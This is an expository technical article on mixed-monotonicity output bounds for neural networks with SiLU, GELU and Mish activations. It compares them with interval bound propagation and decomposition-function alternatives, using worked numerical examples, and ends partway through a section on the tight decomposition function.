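# Mixed-monotonicity bounds for neural networks with SiLU and other non-monotone activations, compared with interval and linear-relaxation bounds

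## Bounding a network's outputs, and what changes when the activation is not monotone

A mixed-monotonicity bound is a guaranteed range for the outputs of a neural network whose inputs may vary within a known box. Such bounds are used in neural network verification, which tries to prove statements about a network for every input in a set, rather than testing inputs one at a time. Most verification methods rely on special properties of the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its weighted inputs. This function has usually been ReLU, the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent, none of which ever decreases. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) adapted a technique from the study of dynamical systems that needs only bounds on the activation's derivative, so it also covers functions such as SiLU, which first decreases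 and then increases.

### The problem

A feedforward network passes a vector of numbers through $L$ layers. Layer $i$ computes

$$x^{(i)} = \Phi\left(W^{(i)}x^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}\right),$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the input and $x^{(L)}$ the output, and training has already fixed the weight matrix $W^{(i)}$ and the bias vector $b^{(i)}$. The function $\Phi$ applies one scalar activation $\varphi$ to each entry of the vector in the bracket. Those entries, before $\varphi$ acts on them, are the pre-activations of the layer's neurons. Many authors leave the activation off the last layer, since a rising function cannot change which output is the largest. Meyer keeps it, because a function that falls and rises can.

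The input can be any vector in a box, meaning that each entry $j$ lies between a lower limit $\underline{x}_j$ and an upper limit $\overline{x}_j$. The box might represent a sensor reading with its margin of error, or a photograph in which every pixel may change by a few hundredths. The output set contains all outputs that the network can produce from inputs in that box. This set is generally not convex, as Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) note in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*. Deciding exactly whether it satisfies a property is NP-complete in general for ReLU networks, as Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022) recall in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*.

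Verification methods therefore often compute an over-approximation instead, which is a simpler set that contains the whole output set. Here the simpler set is again a box, with one interval for each output. A method is sound if its over-approximation always contains the output set.

Suppose an engineer wants to keep the outputs out of an unsafe set. Because the bounds are sound, every output lies in the computed box, so if the box does not touch the unsafe set, no output does. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020) state this as a lemma in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* and extend it to a control loop that contains a network. If the box does touch the unsafe set, the test is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only points that no input produces.

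*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of such a false alarm. A toy network steers an unmanned aircraft using the distance to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the intruder's angle of approach, between 1 and 5. The steering output must not exceed 20. Plain interval arithmetic bounds the output to $[0, 22]$ and so cannot prove that the limit holds, even though the true range, $[6, 16]$, is within it.

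A bound should also be tight. In the aircraft example, the computed interval has width 22 and the true interval has width 10. Xiang and colleagues call the difference, here 12, the excess width. The smallest box that contains the output set is called the interval hull, and even this box can cause false alarms when there are several outputs. For example, if two outputs are always equal, the output set is a diagonal line but its hull is a square, most of which is unreachable.

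*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes complete methods, which are exact, from incomplete methods, whose bounds may be loose. Complete methods use logic solvers or mixed-integer programming and are difficult to scale because in the worst case they amount to exhaustive enumeration. Interval bounds, linear relaxations and mixed-monotonicity bounds are all incomplete. When a proof fails, the user may have to try a tighter method or a smaller input box, and this happens less often when the first bound is tighter.

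How tightly a function can be bounded depends on how it behaves between the points where it is evaluated. A function $f$ is Lipschitz-continuous if some constant $\xi$ satisfies $\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le \xi\|x - y\|$ for all $x$ and $y$, so the output never changes by more than $\xi$ times the change in the input. Its derivative, wherever it exists, is then at most $\xi$ in size. ReLU, the function $\max(0, x)$, is Lipschitz-continuous with $\xi = 1$ despite its kink at zero, but a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 is not. For a function with several inputs and outputs, the Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives $\partial f_i/\partial x_j$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes when only input $j$ changes.

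A function is monotone (here, non-decreasing) if raising any of its inputs never lowers any of its outputs, so $x \le x'$ in every coordinate implies $f(x) \le f(x')$. Over an input box, its outputs are smallest at the lowest corner and largest at the opposite corner, so two evaluations give the exact interval hull. In one dimension, the corners are the ends of the interval.

A monotone activation does not guarantee a monotone network. When a neuron's output rises, a negative weight makes its contribution to the next layer fall, and ordinary trained networks contain weights of both signs. A monotone activation therefore simplifies only the analysis of individual neurons.

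### SiLU and its relatives

The sigmoid linear unit, SiLU for short and also known as Swish, multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input:

$$\varphi(x) = x \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

For large positive $x$, the sigmoid is close to 1, so SiLU is close to $x$. For large negative $x$, the sigmoid shrinks exponentially, faster than $|x|$ grows, so SiLU approaches 0 from below. SiLU has a dip between these extremes. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) argues briefly that the dip has a lowest point because SiLU is continuous, is negative for every $x < 0$, approaches zero as $x \to -\infty$, and grows without limit as $x \to \infty$, so it must attain a negative minimum on a bounded interval.

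Calculus finds the place. The derivative

$$\varphi'(x) = \frac{1 + e^{-x} + xe^{-x}}{(1+e^{-x})^2}$$

vanishes when $e^{-x} = -1/(1+x)$, and a numerical solver gives $x \approx -1.2785$. Substituting this condition back into SiLU gives $\varphi(x) = 1 + x$ at that point, which is why the minimum value, about $-0.2785$, has the same decimals as its location. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an early paper on the function, rounds the pair to $-0.28$ and $-1.28$. To the left of the minimum SiLU falls as $x$ grows, and to the right it rises.

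The related activations GELU and Mish have the same kind of dip. GELU multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $x$, and Mish multiplies $x$ by $\tanh(\ln(1+e^x))$.

| Activation | Formula | Lowest point | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, x)$ | every $x \le 0$ | 0 |
| SiLU (Swish) | $x/(1+e^{-x})$ | $-1.2785$ | $-0.2785$ |
| GELU | $x \cdot P(Z \le x)$, $Z$ standard normal | about $-0.752$ | about $-0.170$ |
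| Mish | $x\tanh(\ln(1+e^x))$ | about $-1.192$ | about $-0.309$ |

Software often computes GELU with an approximation based on the hyperbolic tangent of a cubic polynomial, and the approximation's minimum differs slightly from that of the exact function. A bound valid for a deployed network has to use the formula that the network runs.

These functions are now standard in large models. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) traces how language models moved from ReLU in the original transformer to GELU in BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then to SwiGLU, a unit built around SiLU. According to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU remains the most widely adopted unit of its type and is used in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. Google's T5 v1.1 and Gemma use GELU where SwiGLU uses SiLU (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, 2026). Outside language, *Shifting-based Optimizable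 Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) lists GELU in Vision Transformers and variants of Swish in the YOLO object detectors.

These bounds do not apply directly to language models that use SwiGLU blocks. A SwiGLU block applies SiLU to one linear transformation of its input and multiplies the result, entry by entry, by a second linear transformation of the same input. This product does not fit the layer formula above. Bounds for feedforward SiLU networks cover the SiLU part of the block but would need an extra rule for the multiplication.

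A verifier cannot ignore SiLU's dip by assuming that trained networks mostly run SiLU on large positive numbers, where it is nearly the identity. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the ratio of the size of the vector leaving SiLU to the size of the vector entering it, measured in only one feed-forward block per model and only at the first token of random sequences. The ratio is 0.81 for LLaMA-2-7B, 0.16 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.12 for QwQ-32B, and the other models in the comparison lie between 0.62 and 0.79. On non-negative inputs SiLU returns at least half of its input, so a ratio below 0.5 requires sizeable negative pre-activations.

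### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest sound method. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, one layer at a time, starting from the input box. Each layer takes two steps, one for the weights and one for the activation.

For the weights, write $W = W^+ + W^-$, where $W^+$ keeps the positive entries of $W$ and puts zeros elsewhere, and $W^-$ does the same for the negative entries. A positive weight gives its largest contribution when its input is at the upper limit. A negative weight gives its largest contribution when its input is at the lower limit. If the layer's inputs lie between $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$, the pre-activations $z = Wx + b$ therefore lie between

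$$\underline{z} = W^+\underline{x} + W^-\overline{x} + b \quad\text{and}\quad \overline{z} = W^+\overline{x} + W^-\underline{x} + b.$$

Suppose a neuron has weights 1 and $-2$, no bias, and inputs $x_1 \in [-1, 1]$ and $x_2 \in [0, 1]$. The lower bound is $1\cdot(-1) - 2\cdot 1 = -3$ and the upper bound is $1\cdot 1 - 2\cdot 0 = 1$, so the pre-activation interval is $[-3, 1]$.

Gowal and colleagues do the same calculation with centres and radii. The layer maps the centre $\mu$ of the input box to $W\mu + b$, as it would any input, and the radius $r$ becomes $|W|r$, where $|W|$ replaces each weight by its absolute value. In the example, the centre $(0, 0.5)$ goes to $-1$ and the radius $(1, 0.5)$ goes to 2, which again gives $[-3, 1]$. This version takes two matrix multiplications instead of four. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and almost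 no other sound method needs so little.

The activation $\varphi$ is applied next. If it is non-decreasing, its range over $[\underline{z}, \overline{z}]$ is exactly $[\varphi(\underline{z}), \varphi(\overline{z})]$, which takes two evaluations to compute. For example, the range of ReLU over $[-3, 1]$ is $[0, 1]$. The resulting interval becomes one side of the next layer's input box.

The same endpoint rule fails for SiLU. On $[-3, 1]$, the endpoint values are $\varphi(-3) \approx -0.1423$ and $\varphi(1) \approx 0.7311$, so the rule returns $[-0.1423, 0.7311]$. But the interval contains $-1.2785$, where SiLU is about $-0.2785$, which is below the returned lower bound. On $[-3, -0.5]$, the rule returns a lower bound of $-0.1423$, which is greater than its upper bound of $-0.1888$. Each layer's bounds are guaranteed only if the previous layer's bounds are valid, so an invalid bound at one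 neuron removes the guarantee from everything downstream of it.

The literature mostly excludes non-monotone activations. Xiang and colleagues describe their method as covering general activation functions, but they explicitly assume in their interval formulas that the activation never decreases. *Learning Quasi-LPV Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets with Reduced Conservativeness* (2025) likewise describes IBP as needing little computation but limited to monotonic activations, and for other activations it refers readers to methods that may need far more computation.

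The limitation belongs to the endpoint formula and is easy to remove. SiLU falls as far as $-1.2785$ and rises from there on, so on any bounded interval its maximum sits at one of the two ends. Its minimum sits at $-1.2785$ if that point lies inside the interval, and otherwise at one of the ends. Meyer gives the rule in a more general form. For SiLU it reads

$$\min_{[\underline{z},\overline{z}]}\varphi = \begin{cases} -0.2785 & \text{if } \underline{z} \le -1.2785 \le \overline{z},\\ \min(\varphi(\underline{z}), \varphi(\overline{z})) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \max_{[\underline{z},\overline{z}]}\varphi = \max(\varphi(\underline{z}), \varphi(\overline{z})).$$

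On $[-3, 1]$ the rule returns $[-0.2785, 0.7311]$, and on $[-3, -0.5]$ it returns $[-0.2785, -0.1423]$. On $[-4, -2]$, which is entirely left of the minimum, it returns $[-0.2384, -0.0719]$, where the right endpoint gives the lower bound and the left endpoint gives the upper bound. A program should round the lower bound down and the upper bound up so that rounding error doesn't invalidate the guarantee. The rule adds one comparison per neuron. It also works for GELU and Mish if SiLU's minimum is replaced with theirs. Meyer used the repaired rule to extend IBP to SiLU so that he could compare his own method with a baseline on SiLU networks.

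The repaired rule is exact for a single neuron fed directly from the input box, whether the activation is ReLU or SiLU. Each input appears only once in the weighted sum, so a corner of the box attains the lower limit of the pre-activation and the opposite corner attains the upper limit. By continuity, the pre-activation also takes every value in between, and the activation rule returns the true minimum and maximum over that interval. Any looseness in IBP's bounds on a SiLU network must therefore come from somewhere else.

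### Dependency loss

It comes from putting neurons together. Feed one number $x \in [-3, 1]$ to two identical SiLU neurons and subtract their outputs:

$$h_1 = \varphi(x) \in [-0.2785, 0.7311], \qquad h_2 = \varphi(x) \in [-0.2785, 0.7311],$$
$$y = h_1 - h_2 = 0, \quad\text{but IBP gives}\quad y \in [-1.0095, 1.0095].$$

The bounds on $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both exact, but subtracting them gives a loose bound on the difference. Interval arithmetic pairs the largest value of $h_1$ with the smallest value of $h_2$, as if the two could vary independently, when both depend on the same $x$. This looseness is called dependency loss. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz illustrate it by subtracting an interval from itself, where the answer should be zero but interval arithmetic returns an interval twice as wide as the original.

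The false alarm in the aircraft example has the same cause. The network's two hidden neurons compute $2x + 3y$, with range $[11, 27]$, and $x + y$, with range $[5, 11]$, and the output is the first minus the second. The upper bound of 22 is $27 - 5$, but no single input produces both values, because the first neuron reaches 27 only at $x = 6$, $y = 5$ and the second reaches 5 only at $x = 4$, $y = 1$. Subtracting the formulas before computing the range gives $x + 2y$, which has the correct range $[6, 16]$.

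Dependency loss can arise even within a single activation. SiLU is the product of $x$ and the sigmoid of $x$, so a program with rules for sigmoids and products could bound the sigmoid first and then the product. On $[-3, 1]$ the sigmoid lies in $[0.0474, 0.7311]$, and multiplying the two intervals gives $[-2.1932, 0.7311]$. This interval is sound but nearly three times as wide as the true range, because its lower limit multiplies the sigmoid's value at $x = 1$ by $-3$. Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, found the same weakness in a verifier that built linear bounds for Swish from its two factors. Treating SiLU as a single function, with its minimum known in advance, avoids the problem.

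In a deep network, most neurons of a layer depend on the same inputs and each layer adds its own loss to what it receives. Xiang and colleagues put a ceiling on the total. If $\xi$ is a Lipschitz constant of the activation, the excess width is at most

$$\xi^L \prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W^{(i)}\|$$

times the width of the input box. For SiLU $\xi$ is about 1.1, the largest value of its derivative. With weight matrices of norm 2 and ten layers, the factor is $2.2^{10}$, or roughly 2,700. This is a worst case and many networks stay far below it, but it shows how an interval that is exact at the first layer can be useless at the tenth.

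The upper limit shrinks in proportion to the input box, so cutting the box into pieces, bounding each piece and taking the union can give tighter bounds. Wang and colleagues halve the range of the angle in their example. The two halves give $[2, 16]$ and $[6, 20]$, so the output never exceeds 20 and the property holds. Well-chosen cuts can greatly reduce the number of pieces needed. On a model of a robot arm with two joints, Xiang and colleagues obtained the same output range from 397 well-placed pieces as from a uniform grid of 16,384, in 0.14 seconds instead of 4.4. With many inputs, however, there are too many directions in which to cut. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image would produce $2^{784}$ boxes.

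Another remedy takes less computation but works only at the last layer. To prove that a classifier scores class $a$ above class $b$, one can check that the lower bound of score $a$ exceeds the upper bound of score $b$. Suppose both scores share a hidden neuron $h \in [-0.2785, 0.7311]$, with $a = h + 0.1$ and $b = h$. Score $a$ is always 0.1 higher, but its lower bound is $-0.1785$ and the upper bound of $b$ is 0.7311, so the check fails. Gowal and colleagues merge the final linear layer with the property and bound $a - b$ directly, so the shared $h$ cancels and the proof succeeds. This does not recover dependencies lost in earlier layers.

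Training can also adapt the network to the bound. Gowal and colleagues added the IBP bound to the training objective of ReLU image classifiers, and the networks adjusted until the bound became fairly tight. On handwritten digits whose pixels could each change by up to 0.3, the share of test images without a robustness proof fell to 8.05%, from 19.32% for the best earlier method. Training does not help when a finished network has to be bounded as it is, which is the case Meyer's method addresses. For arbitrary networks, Gowal and colleagues describe the IBP bound as often loose.

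For a trained network, the alternative to splitting the input box is to preserve more of the dependence between neurons. Linear relaxations do this by keeping each neuron's bounds as linear functions, so that shared terms can cancel before numbers are substituted. Mixed-monotone bounds can treat several layers as one function and evaluate it at corners of its input box, where the hidden neurons take values that can occur together.

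## Splitting a function into an increasing and a decreasing part

A monotone function takes its smallest and largest values over a box at two opposite corners. Mixed monotonicity makes a similar shortcut available for functions that both rise and fall. A function $f$ is mixed monotone on a box if there is a second function $g$, with two arguments, such that

- $g(x, x) = f(x)$ for every $x$ in the box,
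- raising the first argument never lowers $g$, and
- raising the second argument never raises $g$.

The arguments may be vectors, in which case "raising" one means that none of its entries decreases. The function $g$ is called a decomposition function for $f$. The simplest decomposition functions come from writing $f$ as a difference $p - q$ of two nondecreasing functions, which gives $g(x, y) = p(x) - q(y)$.

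Two evaluations of $g$ bound $f$ over the whole box. For any $x$ between $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$,

$$g(\underline{x}, \overline{x}) \le g(x, \overline{x}) \le g(x, x) = f(x) \le g(\overline{x}, x) \le g(\overline{x}, \underline{x}).$$

The first step from the left raises the first argument of $g$ from $\underline{x}$ to $x$, and the second step lowers the second argument from $\overline{x}$ to $x$. Neither step can decrease $g$. The other half works the same way.

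The function $f(x) = x^3 - x$ on $[0, 1]$ can be split using $g(x, y) = x^3 - y$, which gives a lower bound of $g(0, 1) = -1$ and an upper bound of $g(1, 0) = 1$. The true range is about $[-0.385, 0]$, so the bounds are sound but loose. They are loose because each bound evaluates the cube at one end of the interval and the linear term at the other, while $f$ evaluates both at the same $x$.

### From dynamical systems to networks

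The idea comes from the study of dynamical systems, in which a fixed rule determines how a state changes over time. In discrete time, the rule is a function that gives the next state, $x^+ = F(x)$, and the reachable set contains every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states. Coogan traces the idea to much older work in a 2020 tutorial, *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems*. The method makes two copies of the state and updates both with a decomposition function, swapping the function's arguments for the second copy. The doubled system is monotone (in a suitable ordering) even if the original is not. One copy follows the lower corner of a box that always contains the true state, and the other follows the upper corner. Early authors used the doubled system mainly to prove that equilibria are stable.

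In *Efficient Finite Abstraction of Mixed Monotone Systems* (2015), Coogan and Arcak replaced a continuous system with a finite one by dividing its state space into boxes. This requires a reachable set for every box, and a decomposition function gives each set from two evaluations, whatever the dimension of the state. Speed matters because, as Coogan points out, such a procedure can require thousands or even millions of reachable sets, and some controllers need an answer within milliseconds.

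The 2015 construction applied only to sign-stable functions, those whose partial derivatives each keep one sign over the box. *On sufficient conditions for mixed monotonicity* (Yang, Mickelin and Ozay, 2018) extended it to functions whose partial derivatives are bounded but may change sign. Meyer, Devonport and Arcak (2019) released *TIRA*, a Matlab library of box-based reachability methods. They considered its main strengths to be simplicity and scalability rather than accuracy. Meyer later adapted the version in their 2021 book, *Interval Reachability Analysis*, to neural networks.

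The method extends easily from dynamical systems to networks, because a layer maps one vector to the next much as a time step does. The book treats functions whose input and output have the same length, and Meyer generalised the result to functions where the lengths differ. Coogan notes that boxes which are as small as possible after one time step are generally no longer so after several, because each step starts from the whole box that the previous step produced. The same dependency loss occurs across the layers of a network, as in interval bound propagation.

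### Meyer's bound

To use any of this, one needs a decomposition function. Meyer builds one from Jacobian bounds, two matrices $\underline{J}$ and $\overline{J}$ such that every partial derivative satisfies $\underline{J}_{ij} \le \partial f_i/\partial x_j \le \overline{J}_{ij}$ throughout the input box. For a network, these bounds come from bounds on the derivative of the activation. Let $J^* = (\underline{J} + \overline{J})/2$ be their centre. For each output $i$ and each input $j$, the sign of the centre fixes a coefficient $\alpha^i_j$ and decides which limit of the input goes into which bound:

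| Centre | Coefficient $\alpha^i_j$ | Lower bound uses $\underline{\xi}^i_j$ equal to | Upper bound uses $\overline{\xi}^i_j$ equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $J^*_{ij} \ge 0$ | $\min(0, \underline{J}_{ij})$ | $\underline{x}_j$ | $\overline{x}_j$ |
| $J^*_{ij} \le 0$ | $\max(0, \overline{J}_{ij})$ | $\overline{x}_j$ | $\underline{x}_j$ |

Write $e_i$ for the product $\alpha^i(\underline{\xi}^i - \overline{\xi}^i)$, where $\alpha^i$ is the row vector of coefficients for output $i$. Then, in what Meyer numbers as Proposition 2, every $x$ in the box satisfies

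$$f_i(\underline{\xi}^i) - e_i \ \le\ f_i(x)\ \le\ f_i(\overline{\xi}^i) + e_i.$$

The vectors $\underline{\xi}^i$ and $\overline{\xi}^i$ are opposite corners of the input box. The centre $J^*_{ij}$ is non-negative when the steepest possible rise of output $i$ along input $j$ is at least as steep as the steepest possible fall. The method then treats the output as increasing in that input, so it sets the input to its lower limit for the lower bound and to its upper limit for the upper bound. If the centre is negative, the method swaps the two limits. If it is zero, either choice is valid. Different outputs of the same network may use different pairs of corners.

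The coefficients pay for slopes of the wrong sign. The coefficient $\alpha^i_j$ is zero if the partial derivative is sign-stable. If the derivative bounds lie on both sides of zero, the size of $\alpha^i_j$ is the smaller of $|\underline{J}_{ij}|$ and $|\overline{J}_{ij}|$. The product works out as

$$e_i = \sum_j |\alpha^i_j|\,(\overline{x}_j - \underline{x}_j),$$

which is never negative. This is the error term. It widens the interval between the two corner values by the same amount at each end.

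The derivation takes a few lines. Fix one output, drop the index $i$, and write

$$f(x) = \big(f(x) - \alpha x\big) + \alpha x.$$

The partial derivative of the bracket with respect to $x_j$ is $\partial f/\partial x_j - \alpha_j$. Under the rising rule $\alpha_j$ is at most $\underline{J}_j$, so this derivative is never negative and the bracket never falls. Since $\alpha_j$ is also at most zero, the term $\alpha_j x_j$ never rises. Under the falling rule both directions are reversed. In every coordinate, then, the bracket is smallest at $\underline{\xi}$ and the linear term is smallest at the opposite corner $\overline{\xi}$. A sum is never smaller than the sum of the two separate minima, so

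$$f(x) \ge f(\underline{\xi}) - \alpha\underline{\xi} + \alpha\overline{\xi} = f(\underline{\xi}) - \alpha(\underline{\xi} - \overline{\xi}).$$

Swapping the corners gives the upper bound. The bounds also hold for functions with kinks, such as ReLU, because the change of a Lipschitz-continuous function along a line is still the integral of its derivative.

If every partial derivative is sign-stable, $\alpha$ is zero and the bounds are $f(\underline{\xi})$ and $f(\overline{\xi})$. The function takes both values, so the interval is exact. Otherwise, the method widens the interval by the error term on each side. The true range contains both corner values, so the interval is too wide by at most twice the error term.

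The construction replaces bounding a function with bounding its partial derivatives, and Yang and colleagues see no general reason why the new problem should be easier. It often is easier in the control problems they had in mind, such as thermal systems and traffic networks, because the physics determines the signs of the derivatives in advance, but nothing comparable determines them for a trained network.

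### One SiLU neuron

Suppose a SiLU neuron receives a pre-activation $x \in [-3, 1]$. The endpoint values are $\varphi(-3) \approx -0.1423$ and $\varphi(1) \approx 0.7311$. On this interval, SiLU's derivative has a minimum of about $-0.0998$ at $x \approx -2.3994$ and a maximum of about $0.9277$ at $x = 1$.

1. The centre is $J^* \approx (-0.0998 + 0.9277)/2 \approx 0.414$. It is positive, so the rising rule applies, with $\underline{\xi} = -3$ and $\overline{\xi} = 1$.
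2. The coefficient is $\alpha = \min(0, -0.0998) = -0.0998$.
3. The error term is $-0.0998 \cdot (-3 - 1) \approx 0.3994$.
4. The lower bound is $-0.1423 - 0.3994 \approx -0.542$, and the upper bound is $0.7311 + 0.3994 \approx 1.130$.

The bound $[-0.542, 1.130]$ has width 1.672, which makes it about two thirds wider than the exact range $[-0.279, 0.731]$, whose width is 1.010. Most of the excess width is at the top. SiLU reaches its maximum on the input interval at the right endpoint, so the corner value there was already exact, and the error term raises it unnecessarily by 0.40. At the bottom, the corner value was too high by 0.136, and the error term lowers it by nearly three times that amount.

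The result is the same if the neuron has several inputs. With the weights 1 and $-2$ from the earlier example, $x_1 \in [-1, 1]$ and $x_2 \in [0, 1]$, the pre-activation $x_1 - 2x_2$ again covers $[-3, 1]$. By the chain rule, the partial derivatives lie in $[-0.0998, 0.9277]$ and $[-1.8553, 0.1997]$. The rising rule applies to the first input and the falling rule to the second, which gives the corners $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, where the pre-activation is $-3$ and $1$. The error term is $0.0998 \cdot 2 + 0.1997 \cdot 1 \approx 0.3994$, as before.

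Smaller input boxes help because the error term is proportional to the width of the box, and the derivative bounds may also tighten. Suppose $[-3, 1]$ is split at its midpoint. On $[-1, 1]$ SiLU is increasing, so the bound is exact. On $[-3, -1]$ the derivative lies between $-0.0998$ and $0.0723$, the falling rule applies, and the bounds are about $[-0.414, 0.002]$. Together the two halves give $[-0.414, 0.731]$, which reduces the width from 1.672 to about 1.14. Splitting at $-1.2785$ instead, where SiLU has its minimum, would give the exact range, because SiLU is decreasing on one piece and increasing on the other. Yang and colleagues recommend subdivision for the same reason, but note that every piece needs a new set of derivative bounds.

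### Decompositions are not unique

The definition requires $g$ to equal $f$ only where the two arguments are equal, so the same $f$ can have more than one valid $g$. Yang and colleagues give the example of the constant function $f(x) = 1$. The choice $g(x, y) = 1$ meets the three conditions, and so does $g(x, y) = x/y$ for positive inputs. On $[1, 2]$, the first gives the exact range and the second gives $[0.5, 2]$.

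Coogan remarks that picking the rule in Meyer's construction by the sign of the centre is often preferable but not necessary for a valid bound. Either rule gives a valid bound for any entry, as long as $\alpha$ comes from that rule's row of the table above. For the neuron on $[-3, 1]$, the falling rule would use $\alpha = 0.9277$ and return $[-2.980, 3.568]$, nearly four times as wide as the interval from the rising rule.

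However, choosing the rule by the sign of the centre does not always give the narrower bounds. On $[-4, -1.1]$, SiLU's derivative lies between $-0.0998$ and $0.0436$. The centre of this range is negative, so Meyer's formula applies the falling rule and returns $[-0.401, 0.055]$, while the rising rule would return $[-0.361, 0.015]$. Choosing by the centre minimises the error term, but the width also depends on the corner values. The rising rule takes its lower corner value, $-0.072$, from the left end of the interval and its upper corner value, $-0.275$, from the right end. The lower corner value is greater than the upper one, which offsets part of the rising rule's larger error term.

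With one input, both intervals have the same midpoint, the average of the function's values at the two endpoints. The narrower interval therefore lies inside the other, and a program could compute both and keep the narrower. With several inputs, this choice arises for each input, and two candidate intervals may overlap without either containing the other. Their intersection is still a valid bound because each contains the true range. *Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (2020) similarly combines two decomposition functions, rather than two intervals, piecewise into a third that gives more accurate reachable sets than either.

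Comparing Meyer's bound with a cruder construction shows how much it gains from using separate upper and lower limits on the derivative. Tahir (2023), in *On the mixed monotonicity of polynomial functions*, recalls that if the absolute value of the derivative never exceeds $L$, then $g(x, y) = f(x) + L(x - y)$ is a decomposition function. For the SiLU neuron, $L = 0.9277$ and the interval has width 8.295. A coefficient of 0.0998 would be enough, because the function never falls more steeply than that, but this construction uses a larger one because $L$ must also cover the rising slopes.

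### A limit on differences of increasing functions

A better choice of $g$ can narrow the interval, but only to a limit. Fingerhut and colleagues, who build and train networks as differences of two increasing networks, prove that for decomposition functions of the form $p(x) - q(y)$, the interval is never narrower than the total variation of $f$, and that some pair $p$, $q$ attains this limit.

For a function of one variable, the total variation is the sum of all its rises and falls. On $[-3, 1]$ SiLU first falls from $-0.1423$ to $-0.2785$, a change of 0.136, and then rises to $0.7311$, a change of 1.010, so its total variation is about 1.146. For a function of several variables, Fingerhut and colleagues take the largest total change along any chain, which is a sequence of points in the box where no coordinate decreases from one point to the next. If the function has several outputs, the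 limit applies to each one.

The proof compares growth. The width of the interval is

$$\big(p(\overline{x}) - q(\underline{x})\big) - \big(p(\underline{x}) - q(\overline{x})\big) = \big(p(\overline{x}) - p(\underline{x})\big) + \big(q(\overline{x}) - q(\underline{x})\big),$$

the total growth of $p$ plus the total growth of $q$. Between two neighbouring points of a chain, $f = p - q$ can change by at most the growth of $p$ plus the growth of $q$ over that step. Summed over the chain, the growth of each function adds up to no more than its growth over the whole box. No chain can therefore produce a total change larger than the width.

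To attain the limit, let $V(x)$ be the total variation that $f$ accumulates between the lower corner $\underline{x}$ and $x$, and set

$$p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(x) + f(x)\big), \qquad q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(x) - f(x)\big).$$

The difference $p - q$ is $f$, and the sum $p + q$ is $V$. Between any two points $x \le x'$, $V$ increases by at least $|f(x') - f(x)|$, so $p$ and $q$ are both nondecreasing. Over the whole box, $V$ increases by exactly the total variation of $f$.

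For the SiLU neuron, this recipe splits the function at its minimum. Left of $-1.2785$, $p$ is constant and $q$ falls with SiLU, while to the right $q$ is constant and $p$ rises with SiLU. The resulting interval is $[-0.279, 0.867]$. The lower bound is exact, but the upper bound is 0.136 too high because it adds the value of $q$ at $-3$, before SiLU falls to its minimum, to the value of $p$ at $1$, after SiLU has risen again.

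Yang and colleagues had earlier shown that mixed monotonicity is very common, since it holds for every one-variable function with finite total variation. They used the classical Jordan decomposition, which splits such a function into $V(x)$ and the decreasing function $f(x) - V(x)$. This makes the increasing part larger than necessary. For $x^2$ on $[-1, 1]$, whose range is $[0, 1]$, it gives $[-1, 3]$. Halving as above would give $[0, 2]$, and the construction from derivative bounds gives $[-3, 5]$. Derivative bounds can also be tighter than the Jordan decomposition. For $f(x) = -x$ the derivative is sign-stable, so derivative bounds give the exact range, while the Jordan decomposition does not.

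The table lists the intervals for the SiLU neuron on $[-3, 1]$. The first row is for the tight decomposition function, defined at the end of this section.

| Decomposition | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight decomposition function (exact range) | $-0.279$ | $0.731$ | 1.010 |
| Best difference of two increasing functions | $-0.279$ | $0.867$ | 1.146 |
| Jordan decomposition | $-0.415$ | $1.003$ | 1.418 |
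| Meyer's Proposition 2 | $-0.542$ | $1.130$ | 1.672 |
| One bound $L$ on the size of the derivative | $-3.853$ | $4.442$ | 8.295 |

With a single input, Meyer's bound always comes from a difference of two increasing functions, so the limit applies to it. With several inputs, the limit may not apply. For example, a SiLU neuron might compute $\varphi(x_1 - x_2)$ for $x_1 \in [1, 2]$ and $x_2 \in [0, 1]$. The pre-activation lies in $[0, 2]$, where SiLU is increasing, so the output increases in $x_1$ and decreases in $x_2$. Both partial derivatives are therefore sign-stable, and Meyer's bound gives the exact range $[0, 1.762]$. Along the chain from $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$, the output rises from 0.731 to 1.762 and falls back to 0.731, a total change of 2.061. Every difference $p(x) - q(y)$ must then give a width of at least 2.061, compared with 1.762 for Meyer's bound. Meyer's bound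 is narrower because its decomposition function can take $x_1$ from its first argument and $x_2$ from its second in a single evaluation of $f$, which a difference of separate functions cannot do.

### The tight decomposition function

Without any restriction on the form of $g$, there is a best choice. For a function of one variable, Tahir gives it as

$$g(x, y) = \begin{cases} \text{the smallest value of } f \text{ on } [x, y] & \text{if } x \le y,\\ \text{the largest value of } f \text{ on } [y, x] & \text{if } x > y. \end{cases}$$

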